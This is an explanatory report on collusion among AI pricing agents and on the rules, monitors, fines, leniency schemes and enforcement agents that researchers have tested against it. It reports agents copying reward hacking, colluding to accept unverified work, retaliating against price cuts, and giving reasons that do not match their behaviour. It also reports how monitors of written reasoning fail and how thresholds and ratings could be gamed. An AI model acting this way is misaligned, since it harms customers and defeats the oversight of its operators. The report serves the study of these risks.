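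Copies do not always choose what is best for them as a group. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate and all settled on the same strategy, but then they all defected together and lost most of their potential earnings. Agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117. A cartel of copies might therefore be unusually stable until something makes one member cut its price, and then collapse all at once.

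Copies would also have to be almost identical. In the naming test, 12 of the 30 agents chose something else. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 99.9% chance of keeping its price up, there is a 37% chance that all of them do. Real sellers would differ more than copies in a laboratory because they have different costs, customers and histories. Anthropic expects these differences to make agents in real use less uniform, but still more alike than people in the same situation.

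### Talk and imitation

*Agentic AI*, by Prompers, Ford and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Linklaters, describes a thread titled "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels." on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents in the thread argued for forming cartels with one another. This discussion is not evidence that any agent fixed a price.

Agents may still imitate misconduct they see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade agents to cheat by writing code just to pass the test. The experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest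 code.

When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

In a separate experiment with smaller teams, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Behavior varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat, even when the team's record showed that the system had accepted it, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

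Similar imitation among pricing agents could either spread a cartel or destroy it. Sellers that see their neighbours charging 7 euros might do the same, but one seller charging 5 euros could set off a wave of price cuts. Vaid's agents had no customers to lose, so their behaviour does not show which is more likely. The habit also did not last in the networks, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

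## How have researchers built rules and enforcement into agent societies?

Vaid's agents had instructions not to cheat, but many did. Multi-agent researchers call such a rule a norm, an explicit statement of what agents must, may or must not do. Some designs rely on every programmer to build the norms into their agents. Others make the norms impossible to break, or let agents break them and punish those that do.

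### Traffic laws for robots

In the early 1990s Stanford University planned to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building, with different members of a department programming them. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes keeping such robots from colliding with a social law, a restriction that designers fix in advance and every programmer builds in. If all robots keep to the right, for example, they never meet head-on and don't need to exchange messages. Without such a law, a single programmer for all the robots would have to revise the work whenever one arrived or left, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might do little else.

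A social law can be too strict. Shoham and Tennenholtz imagined robots that move one step at a time on a square grid and collide if two reach the same point. Their first law sends all robots along one winding route through every point. This prevents collisions, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach a point next to it.

Another of their laws works for any number of robots below 100. Each robot travels from near the bottom right corner to the top left by any shortest route, then returns along the top and right edges. A robot that set out earlier is always closer to the top left corner, so two robots never reach the same point at the same time. Each robot can reach any destination within 400 steps, even though it cannot see the others. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, though designers need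 to do it only once.

The guarantee holds only if every robot obeys. Programmers have good reason to make their robots comply, since a collision damages both machines. But a company might earn more if its pricing agent ignored a social law. Some social laws would also help a cartel. For example, a rule that keeps each company's vans in its own district prevents wasted journeys but gives each company a local monopoly.

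### One bid at the fish market

Designers who do not trust agents to obey rules can use regimentation, which makes forbidden actions impossible. For instance, a road operator can close a lane instead of fining the drivers who use it. Researchers have applied this idea in electronic institutions, which *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues) describes as the software counterpart of human institutions. Agents in an electronic institution act by sending messages, and a program passes on only the messages that the rules allow.

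*Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments* (Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2000) describes an early example modeled on the traditional fish auction, in which an auctioneer calls falling prices until someone bids. Every buyer, human or program, had a permanent identity and could reach the market only through its own intermediary program, which controlled what the buyer could say and when.

Suppose a box of fish starts at 30 euros and the price falls by 1 euro at a time. One buyer bids at 20 euros. Its intermediary passes the bid on because the round is open and the buyer is allowed to take part. The auction house then checks the buyer's credit. If the buyer has 50 euros of credit, the house deducts 20 and the buyer gets the box. If it has only 15, the house fines it, say 5 euros, and restarts the round at a higher price, say 25. A buyer that cannot pay the fine has to leave the room.

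If two buyers bid at the same price, the auctioneer also restarts the bidding at a higher price, and after too many ties in a row picks one of them at random. If the price reaches the seller's minimum without a bid, the auctioneer withdraws the box. The fish market makes some breaches impossible, such as bidding out of turn, and fines buyers for others, such as bidding money they do not have.

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) generalised the design so that one piece of software could run any institution whose rules a designer had written down. Each outside agent communicates only with its own intermediary, called a governor. The governor forwards the agent's messages to a scene manager, a program that runs one activity, such as an auction. The scene manager checks each message against the rules and what has happened so far. In a demonstration, a buyer called BIGWire asked for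 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejected the message, and the governor reported the failure to BIGWire. Governors also keep a list of what their agents owe, such as payment for an offer they have accepted.

Regimentation works regardless of what an agent wants or would gain by breaking a rule, but it covers only actions that pass through the software. A governor cannot stop two buyers from talking elsewhere, and it can force a buyer to pay only if the institution controls the buyer's money, as the fish market did.

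### When does a fine work?

Norm enforcement leaves agents free to break a rule and sanctions them afterwards. It suits rules that no program can check in time, and rules that agents ought to break in an emergency. Suppose a breach is worth g to an agent, the system detects it with probability p, and the sanction costs the agent s. An agent that cares only about its expected profit complies when

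p × s > g.

In the three-company example, fixing prices earns each agent an extra 60 euros a day. If inspectors detect a breach one time in ten, the fine for each day of price fixing has to exceed 600 euros to deter it.

Inspectors also have to be able to collect the fine. If an agent has left a deposit of 200 euros and can return under a new name at no cost, it can lose at most 200 euros. Inspectors then have to catch it more than 30% of the time to deter it from breaking the rules.

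### What a monitor can observe

The chance of detection depends on monitoring, which Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) treat as the foundation of sanctioning and accountability. A monitor may be unable to observe what a norm refers to. For example, a rule might forbid sellers to charge more than twice their cost, but the monitor observes only prices. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout proposed in 2013 to add monitors until together they could observe everything that matters. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan instead adapted the norm to what the monitor can check.

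In this example, the designer could replace the rule with a price ceiling of 6 euros. The ceiling is easy to enforce, but it prohibits a seller with costs of 4 euros from charging 7, which the original rule allows. It also allows a seller with costs of 1 euro to charge 5, which the original rule forbids.

Monitors that share their observations can detect violations that none of them could detect alone. Testerink, Dastani and Meyer studied networks of such monitors in *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*. For example, if no company may serve more than two districts and each monitor watches one district, the monitors have to combine their observations to catch a violator.

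Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, warn that a supervisor at the top of a hierarchy becomes a bottleneck if it receives all the raw data from a large group of agents. Agents lower down can summarise the data, at the risk of losing details that matter. For example, daily average prices would hide a price cut that a rival matched within minutes.

### Paying agents to monitor one another

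When there are many agents, they could monitor each other if they had a reason to. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a scheme that rewards agents for monitoring. Their example is a website where agents post content and a norm forbids material such as copyrighted images. An agent pays one token for each post. It can earn tokens by checking other agents' posts before they appear, but only if it finds a breach.

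If one post in five breaks the norm by accident, a checker receives five tokens for each breach it finds, so a check earns one token on average, the price of a post. Agents that are running out of tokens volunteer to check. Posting fees go to randomly chosen agents, and randomly chosen agents pay the rewards, so the number of tokens stays constant. Newcomers start with none, so an agent gains nothing by leaving and returning under a new name. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens settled after about five rounds per agent, even from an extreme starting point.

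This scheme can catch every accidental breach, but Alechina and colleagues proved that it cannot catch every deliberate one in equilibrium. If checkers caught every deliberate breach, no agent would attempt one. Checkers would then find nothing, earn nothing and stop checking, and agents would again gain by breaking the norm.

The system therefore has to tolerate a few breaches. Suppose a permitted post is worth 1 to its author, and a forbidden one is worth 4 if it appears and nothing if a checker finds it. The author gains nothing by breaking the norm if the system checks three quarters of all posts. In general, if a forbidden post is worth κ, the system has to check a share of

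1 − 1/κ.

If the designer wants forbidden posts to make up 1% of submissions, the system checks a larger share of submissions when the rate is above 1% and a smaller share when it is below. A checker that finds a forbidden post gets 100 tokens. Fines would greatly reduce the monitoring needed. If the site could collect a fine worth 26 on the same scale, it would need to check only one post in ten.

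The scheme assumes that a checker never misses a breach and can easily prove it to others. For matters of judgement, such as whether an encyclopedia article is balanced, the same researchers had designed committees of randomly chosen agents that vote on each submission (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*). A member that votes against a submission gains tokens if the majority agrees, and any member that disagrees with the majority loses one token.

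If each member misjudges one submission in ten, and their mistakes are independent, a committee of ten accepts about one bad submission in 6,800. Ten members running on the same language model might well make the same mistakes, and then the committee would be little better than one member. Honest voting is an equilibrium, but so is approving every submission without checking it. Alechina and colleagues expect honest voting to prevail because most members want the community's standards upheld.

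### Scores that agents give one another

A bad reputation can work as a sanction even when nobody can collect a fine. Alechina and colleagues describe a system by Grizard and others in which controller agents lower the reputation of agents that break norms. Other agents then avoid dealing with the violators, which eventually excludes them.

In many markets, reputation comes from ratings by trading partners, so a group can inflate its members' scores by trading among themselves. Suppose ten sellers each have 20 honest ratings that average 3 out of 5. If they arrange sham trades and each gives every other member five ratings of 5, each seller will have 65 ratings with an average of 4.4.

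If the market counts only one rating from each partner, the average falls to 3.6, but the sellers can raise it again by registering more names. A fee on every trade would make sham trades more expensive, though honest traders would pay it too. The market could also give a rating less weight when the agent that gave it has dealt with few agents outside the group.

Reputation is a weak defence against cartels even when all ratings are honest, because customers can only report harm they notice. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices but rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Customers may give excellent ratings to a cartel that delivers parcels on time. Cartel members could also use bad ratings to punish a seller that cuts its price.

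### When every single act is allowed

Most of these designs check one agent's action against a rule, but a cartel can consist entirely of actions that the rules allow. Suppose three buyers at the fish auction agree that only one of them will bid for each box. The other two send no messages, so their governors have nothing to reject. The third makes a valid bid and has enough credit to pay. The auction's records would show low prices but no evidence of the agreement.

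A designer could write more specific rules, such as having governors block messages about prices between competitors. That would stop open agreements like those among the vending agents, at least inside the institution. It would not stop an offer made through bids, like Mannesmann's in the German spectrum auction, because an auction house has to let bids through. A price ceiling limits the harm whether or not there is a cartel, but someone has to know the right ceiling and change it when costs change.

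A ban on retaliation would be harder to write, because honest sellers also lower their prices when a rival does. GPT-5.2 punished price cuts in Tran and Yu's market by matching more of a rival's cut than an honest seller would. An enforcer would need to know a lot about costs and demand to distinguish retaliation from honest competition.

Electronic institutions are probably the best starting point for policing cartels, because a scene manager receives the whole group's messages and its rules can refer to what other agents have done. The manager could also delay news of a rival's price cut. Electronic institutions mainly lack a rule that describes a cartel without also covering honest competitors, a problem that *Institutional AI* addresses with what it calls a governance graph. The token scheme is less suitable, since Alechina and colleagues limit it to norms that forbid single actions.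 It also requires most checkers to be independent of the agents they check, and they would not be if most sellers belonged to the cartel.

### Asking agents to explain themselves

Some researchers now want agents to help enforce rules by explaining their own conduct and questioning that of others. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) describe how this might work, using a process from research on public administration. One agent explains what it did, and another questions it and then reaches a judgement. The result may be a sanction, compensation or a change to the rules.

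In their fictional example, robots help after an earthquake. A supply robot makes way for a rescue robot, takes a detour and meets an obstacle not on its map, so injured people wait hours longer for supplies. The human operator asks why it did not request a new map. The robot replies that a norm allowed such requests only if its map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and orders the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often. A few days later several drones fail, and the operator has to account for that order.

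Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda rather than a working system. Researchers have studied norms in multi-agent systems for more than 25 years, but the agenda's open questions are still basic: which records an agent should keep, when an inquiry is worth the resources it takes, and how to fix one agent's fault without burdening all the others. Cranefield and Oren also mention the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible when a group causes a failure. An investigator would face the same difficulty with a cartel whose members never made an agreement.

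In their model, an inquiry starts when someone notices a failure or a poor result. A cartel may not prompt one, because its members' owners see good results and customers may not know that a lower price was possible. If someone did ask an agent why it charged 7 euros, it could truthfully answer that this was the most profitable price given its rivals' prices. LLM agents may also give reasons that do not match their behaviour, as several of the models Tran and Yu tested did.

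The agents' records may be more useful than their explanations. Cranefield and Oren suggest that an agent record what it knew at each decision, which options it considered and what happened next. An investigator would need much of the same information to copy a market and force a price cut in the copy.

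## Can enforcement agents break up a cartel?

An investigator who has found a cartel still has to make it unprofitable. An enforcement agent is an agent or program that detects breaches by other agents and acts on them, usually by imposing a cost. As with any fine, the expected cost has to match or exceed the gain. *Institutional AI* writes this deterrence condition for a cartel as

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that the enforcer detects the cartel and acts, S is the sanction, and Δπ is what the member gains by colluding instead of competing.

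Suppose a cartel brings each member 100 euros, the enforcer detects it with probability 0.2, and the sanction is 500 euros. The expected sanction is 0.2 × 500 = 100 euros, just enough to cancel the gain. If the sanction were 400 euros, a member would still gain 20 euros on average.

The gain and the probability of detection must cover the same period. If the enforcer has a one-in-five chance of detecting the cartel over ten days, and each member gains 100 euros a day, the sanction has to be 5,000 euros. The enforcer also needs to estimate Δπ, which depends on what the members would have earned by competing, and nobody observes those earnings while the cartel lasts.

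### A ladder of warnings, fines and suspensions

*Institutional AI*, published in January 2026, tested this approach on LLM agents that divide a market. It used the setting of Lin and colleagues, in which two firms decide each round how much to make of each of two products. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

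If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm an extra 356 a round.

The study compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion, market division and output restriction, and a notice that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, two programs enforced the rules. Three of the six model configurations paired a model with itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three paired two different models. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each configuration.

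The first program, a detector, looked for four signs of collusion in the quantities the firms produced:

- both firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time
- both firms making nearly the same amount for many rounds
- one firm dominating a product
- a firm specialising in one product

The second program, a controller, decided how to respond to each case. It started with a warning and no fine. If the problem continued, it fined the firm 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend the firm for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Two clean rounds earned a firm a credit that lowered its fine by one step.

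Before the first round, a public file listed every possible warning, fine and way to recover, and the controller could do only what was in the file. This arrangement resembles the electronic institutions described earlier. Every round, each firm read a notice giving its own status, its competitor's status and advice on how to recover.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe):

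| Condition | Severe | Strong or severe | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Enforcement | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six configurations. The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with the ban than without it.

The fines were large enough that they could deter firms from dividing the market. A firm that earns 1,800 by doing so pays a fine of 630 at the lowest rate. That fine alone deters the firm if its chance of paying in any round is at least 56%. At the highest rate, a 20% chance is enough.

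### What the result leaves open

The enforcer was a fixed program that compared numbers with thresholds, so the experiment does not show that a reasoning agent could do the job. However, a fixed program is cheaper and easier to check.

A more serious problem is that the enforcer penalised nearly the same things that the researchers measured. The collusion score depends only on how much each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each product, which are two of the four signs the detector looked for. The notices also told firms to "diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this advice would improve its score whether or not customers paid less.

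The score can also misjudge the harm to customers. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, each favoring a different product, 85 units of each product reach the market and the price is 57.50. That is below the competitive price, but the study's formula rates it as severe collusion. If each firm instead makes 30 units of both products, the price is 70, the same as when they divide the market completely, and each firm earns 1,500, more than it would by competing. The formula scores this as 0. The detector might still catch it because the firms' quantities are identical, but the reported results would not show whether it had.

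The firms' total profit fell by 16% under enforcement, but part of that drop was due to fines. The result is good evidence that enforcement can stop LLM agents from dividing a market, but much weaker evidence that it lowers prices.

The threat of punishment was usually not enough by itself. The controller had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The firms seem to have changed their behaviour mostly after the controller acted against them, so the scheme corrected collusion more often than it prevented it.

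The researchers also chose the fines and credits by trying several versions in the same market and keeping those that reduced severe collusion. They fixed the rules before the final runs, which makes the comparison fair, but the rules might do worse in a market they weren't tuned for. The researchers also warn that firms could learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

### An enforcer that reasons

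Researchers at Mila, IBM Research and Tara Research tested a language model as the enforcer in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Two sellers, each running on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. A third copy, the "Warden", could fine them.

The sellers captured 44% of the extra profit available from collusion without the Warden and 39% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The Warden's fines usually came to only a few percent of the sellers' profit, while collusion accounted for about 18% of that profit. The fines would have been too small even if they had all fallen on guilty sellers. This Warden was therefore too mild, but the experiment leaves open whether a stronger model instructed to set adequate fines would do better.

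Telling the sellers that someone would monitor their behaviour reduced their share of the extra profit to 28%, though this too could be due to chance. Telling them to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, so customers paid more, but the sellers earned less because they chose their prices badly. A newer model, GPT-5.4, followed such instructions better.

The same researchers tested whether an enforcer could detect collusion by reading the agents' reasoning. They changed the sellers' behaviour by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal state as it wrote. They derived the pattern by comparing the reasoning that preceded shifts towards collusion with the reasoning that preceded shifts towards competition. With the pattern at one strength, the sellers charged 1.49, close to the Nash benchmark of 1.47, and captured 1% of the extra profit. With the opposite setting,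 they captured 78%. Another copy of the model read their reasoning at each setting, and its estimate of the probability that they were colluding stayed between 32% and 34%. Seven different models did no better.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) also concludes that monitoring the written reasoning of LLM pricing agents cannot detect their collusion. An enforcer that relied on this monitoring would have a low p in the deterrence condition, however large its fines. It would do better to look at prices, or to force a price cut in a copy of the market, as Tran and Yu did.

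In that study, changing the model's internal state brought prices closer to the competitive level than any prompt or fine did. But this requires access to the model's internals, which an outside enforcer would not normally have.

### A warning, damages or another seller

A fine can be a fixed sum or depend on how much the cartel overcharged. In a 2005 model, the economist Joseph Harrington showed that damages that grow with the overcharge give a cartel a reason to hold its price down. A fixed fine gives no such reason to a cartel that has already accepted the risk, because the fine is the same whether the cartel overcharges by a little or a lot.

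*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared this idea with two other measures, using pairs of sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1. The first measure added a sentence to the prompt warning that a regulator monitored the market and might impose penalties. The second deducted expected damages from the sellers' profits. The third added another seller, a simple program that chose a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period.

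Garra used the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment, in which the first had produced higher prices. Each combination had seven runs of 300 periods:

| Measure | Price, first prompt | Price, second prompt | Competitive price | Runs above it, first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
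| Another seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 0 of 7 |

To set damages, the regulator compared the average price each period with the Nash and monopoly benchmarks. The higher the price had been over the last 25 periods, the higher the probability of detection. The regulator also kept a running total of each seller's overcharges, in which older ones gradually counted for less. It then multiplied this total by the probability of detection and deducted the result from the seller's profit, instead of occasionally imposing a large fine.

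If both sellers hold the monopoly price of 1.93, each earns 33.8 a period before the deduction, which is 11.5 more than the 22.3 it would earn by competing. Once the overcharges have built up, they total about 24.7 and the probability of detection is 0.66, so the regulator deducts 16.3 a period. This is more than the gain, so each seller would be better off competing.

A cartel that knew the formula could still profit from colluding. The probability of detection stays at 0.02 until the price has moved a fifth of the way between the two benchmarks. At a price of 1.56, each seller would earn about 3.5 more per period than by competing, even after the deduction. Garra's sellers did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profits. Their notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

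The regulator also has to know both benchmarks. Garra could calculate them only because a researcher running a simulation knows every cost and the exact demand formula. If the sellers' costs rose from 1.00 to 1.20 a unit, the competitive price would be about 1.65, and a regulator still using the old benchmarks would take about a tenth of the profit of two sellers that were competing honestly.

The extra seller had the largest effect, although it did not try to undercut anyone. Part of this effect is ordinary competition, since a third seller lowers the competitive price to 1.39. But the two LLM sellers charged even less than that, which suggests that the newcomer also disrupted the way they followed each other's prices. Garra notes that prices below the competitive level are not necessarily a good target for a regulator. The newcomer does not need to know anyone's costs or detect a cartel,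 but it must supply the product, which is easy in a simulation but would be expensive in a real market such as parcel delivery.

All these results come from one model and seven runs per condition, and Garra calls them exploratory. With the second prompt, prices were already below the competitive level and were slightly higher after the warning and the damages, probably by chance.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

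Garra's measures were in place from the start of each run, but an enforcer will more often arrive after a cartel has formed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what ends established collusion, though not in a market.

Two agents each checked a piece of code for faults, then decided whether to accept the other's work. A rule allowed them to accept it only after reading the other's complete record of the check. These records were between 2,000 and 24,000 characters long, but the agents could send each other only messages of up to 200 characters. The only way to follow the rule was therefore to reject everything. The agents received 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work, so accepting usually earned them more points. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents accepted.

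Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it in several ways, changing one thing each time. There were 15 such histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards:

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, and agents were told so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
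| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories erased, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories erased, reward continued | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Stopping the reward usually did not stop the collusion. The agents had a record of accepting short summaries and kept doing so. The 10-point penalty did little unless a message explained it. But the penalty was the same size as the reward for a correct verdict, so it only cancelled the usual gain from accepting. In the deterrence condition, p was 1 and S roughly equalled Δπ. A larger penalty might have worked better.

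Replacing one agent ended the collusion only when the reward had also stopped. Even then, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer always refused. When the reward continued, the newcomer also learned to accept unverified work. With GPT-6-Luna, half of the pairs were colluding again within five rounds, compared with 2 of 15 pairs in which both agents were new. Using a different model for the newcomer did not prevent collusion from returning.

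Erasing only part of the agents' memory often failed to stop collusion. Cahyono erased either the past messages, the agents' private reflections or the reasons they had given for their verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and erased part, though sometimes at a much lower rate.

The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete records, and gave them faulty work to check. With no penalty and their memories intact, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

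A price cartel has no equally simple remedy. Its reward is the profit from high prices, which continues for as long as customers pay them, so the rows in which the reward continued are more relevant. Judging by those rows, replacing a single pricing agent would probably not be enough. Erasing all the agents' memories might delay a new cartel, but it would also delete what they had learned about their customers. Cahyono also tried two market games but could not use them for this test, because newly started agents did not reliably compete in them and so there was no competitive behaviour to return to.

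An enforcer with enough power could correct the offender directly. Tamang and Bora (2025), in *Enforcement Agents*, simulated six drones guarding a zone, one of which ignored approaching enemies. If an enforcement agent came close enough to notice, it switched the faulty drone back to normal behaviour. The drones always failed without an enforcement agent. The paper reports a 7.4% success rate with one, but its list of runs shows one success in 30, or 3.3%. With two, the drones succeeded in 8 of 30 runs. The experiment had no cartel, and the faulty drone had nothing to gain from its fault. A regulator would rarely have the power to rewrite a company's agent.

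### Which human remedies have researchers tried on agents?

Competition authorities have used many other methods against human cartels. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort them into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents. Their work is mainly conceptual, and they did not test the proposals themselves. The last column gives the closest experiments:

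| Human method | Version for AI agents | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, loss of tools or messages, exclusion from the market | Fines and suspensions in *Institutional AI*; damages by Garra |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report; rewards for informers | Apparently none on a cartel of LLM agents |
| Monitoring and audits | Complete logs, overseer agents, random checks, replays | Mostly tests of detection, such as the forced price cuts of Tran and Yu |
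| Market design | New sellers, different models, delayed or hidden information | The extra seller of Garra; mixed models and hidden prices by Keppo and colleagues |
| Governance | Independent oversight, gradual release, a way to shut agents down | Apparently none on a price cartel |

Sanctions have the most evidence behind them. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers paid a penalty for high prices. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. An owner could evade a ban with the false-name trick, by changing the banned agent slightly and registering it again. Fining the owner avoids this problem, provided the enforcer knows who the owner is.

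Idowu and colleagues suggest auditing agents both when prices look suspicious and at random times, so that agents cannot learn when to behave. An auditor could also replay a period with the agents' messages removed and see whether they still coordinate. *Colosseum* (2026) offers a related method for teams of LLM agents that are supposed to share a goal. It measures how far some members' actions serve their own coalition at the expense of the team, and has a language model read their messages. The method finds coalitions but does not break them up, and competing sellers have no common goal against which to measure their actions.

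Changes to the market have worked against human sellers. When a fourth mobile operator entered the French market in 2012, the three existing operators launched cheap brands they had been holding back. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price increases that they were not committed to. But some changes could interfere with other methods of fighting cartels. Randomly renaming sellers so that they cannot punish one another would also make it harder for customers and enforcers to track them. Limits on messages might stop agents from reporting a cartel.

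### Why might leniency split a cartel?

A leniency programme gives immunity, or a much lower fine, to the first cartel member that reports the others. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros this way, while the European Commission fined the other members a total of 2.93 billion.

Suppose two sellers can each gain another 100 euros from their cartel. An enforcer working alone detects the cartel with probability 0.2 and, if it does, fines each seller 400 euros. The expected fine is 80 euros, so each seller expects to come out 20 euros ahead and, by the deterrence condition, the cartel survives.

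The enforcer now offers immunity to the first seller that reports the cartel. A seller that reports alone gives up the future gain but pays nothing, and the other pays 400. If both report, each has an even chance of being first:

| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | +20 | −400 |
| Report | 0 | −200 |

If each seller is certain that the other will stay silent, both do best to stay silent. But a small doubt is enough to change this. If r is the probability that the other seller reports, staying silent is better only if

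20 × (1 − r) − 400 × r > −200 × r,

which means that r must be below 1/11, or about 9%. The enforcer has not become any better at detecting cartels or raised its fine. It has given each member a reason to fear the other.

This could make leniency more effective in a large cartel. If each of 100 other members has only a 0.1% chance of reporting, the probability that at least one reports is over 9%. But this calculation assumes that the members decide independently. If they are copies of one model that always make the same choice, none can report first while the others stay silent. They all report or all stay silent, and only silence is profitable.

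Leniency may also fail because agents exploit it. They could report honest competitors, or form cartels and take turns collecting the reward for ending them. An enforcer therefore has to verify every report and avoid rewards so generous that agents seek out reporting for profit.

The agents in many cartels may have nothing to report. The vending agents in Andon Labs' tests had messages they could hand over, but the copies of Qwen3-0.6B that Tran and Yu trained had never made an agreement. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may take part in such a cartel without representing the collusion internally, and so would have nothing to confess.

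They describe a rule by Banerjee (2023) that protects the first seller to cut its price, without requiring a confession. If the others retaliate by cutting their prices, the platform makes up the seller's lost revenue. In the earlier example, a delivery agent that undercuts the others loses 60 euros a day once they follow, so a payment of that amount would remove the deterrent to undercutting. In theory, the platform never has to pay, because every member expects the others to cut their prices and immediately cuts its own. In practice, the platform would still have to distinguish retaliation from honest competition, which is as hard as it is under a ban on retaliation.

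## Who would police the enforcers, and could they keep up?

An enforcement agent may skip its checks, accuse honest sellers, or take a share of the cartel's profit to stay silent. A second agent could watch it but may be no more reliable. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traced the problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it pointless to guard wives because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz added that an endless chain of guardians is impossible, and that even guardians who each watch several others may run out of capacity.

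### How many guardians would it take?

The chain can be shorter than it sounds. If each guardian can watch 100 agents, a million agents need 10,000 enforcers, the enforcers need 100 supervisors, and the supervisors need one guardian at the top. That makes 10,101 guardians, about 1% of the population. In general, if each guardian can watch k others, N agents need about

N / (k − 1)

guardians. If each can watch only two, there must be about as many guardians as agents. An enforcer that only compares prices might watch thousands of sellers, while one that copies markets and forces price cuts could probably watch far fewer.

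*Norm governed multiagent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2003) describes a chain of this kind for software. Its "defender agents" have a duty to detect and punish breaches, and a normative system, which issues the rules, watches the defenders. An ordinary agent obeys because it expects a defender to punish breaches, and the defender does its duty because it expects the normative system to check. This still leaves open who watches the normative system.

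Hurwicz suggested several ways to end the chain. Some officials are honest and have the power to correct others. Voters can dismiss a supervisor who tolerates corruption, so the people being guarded are also the final guardians. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, with guard 2 watching guard 1, guard 3 watching guard 2, and guard 1 watching guard 3. The circle works if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest. It would work less well for three copies of one model, which may all overlook the same thing. Voters can only punish failures they notice, and customers often do not notice a cartel.

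Who can act as guardian also depends on where the agents meet. A study for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, shared environments whose members accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. In a shared marketplace, the operator is the natural enforcer, but it may profit from a cartel even without taking a bribe. If it charges sellers a 10% commission, it earns 50 cents on a 5-euro parcel delivery, but 70 cents if a cartel raises the price to 7 euros.

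### Punishing those who do not punish

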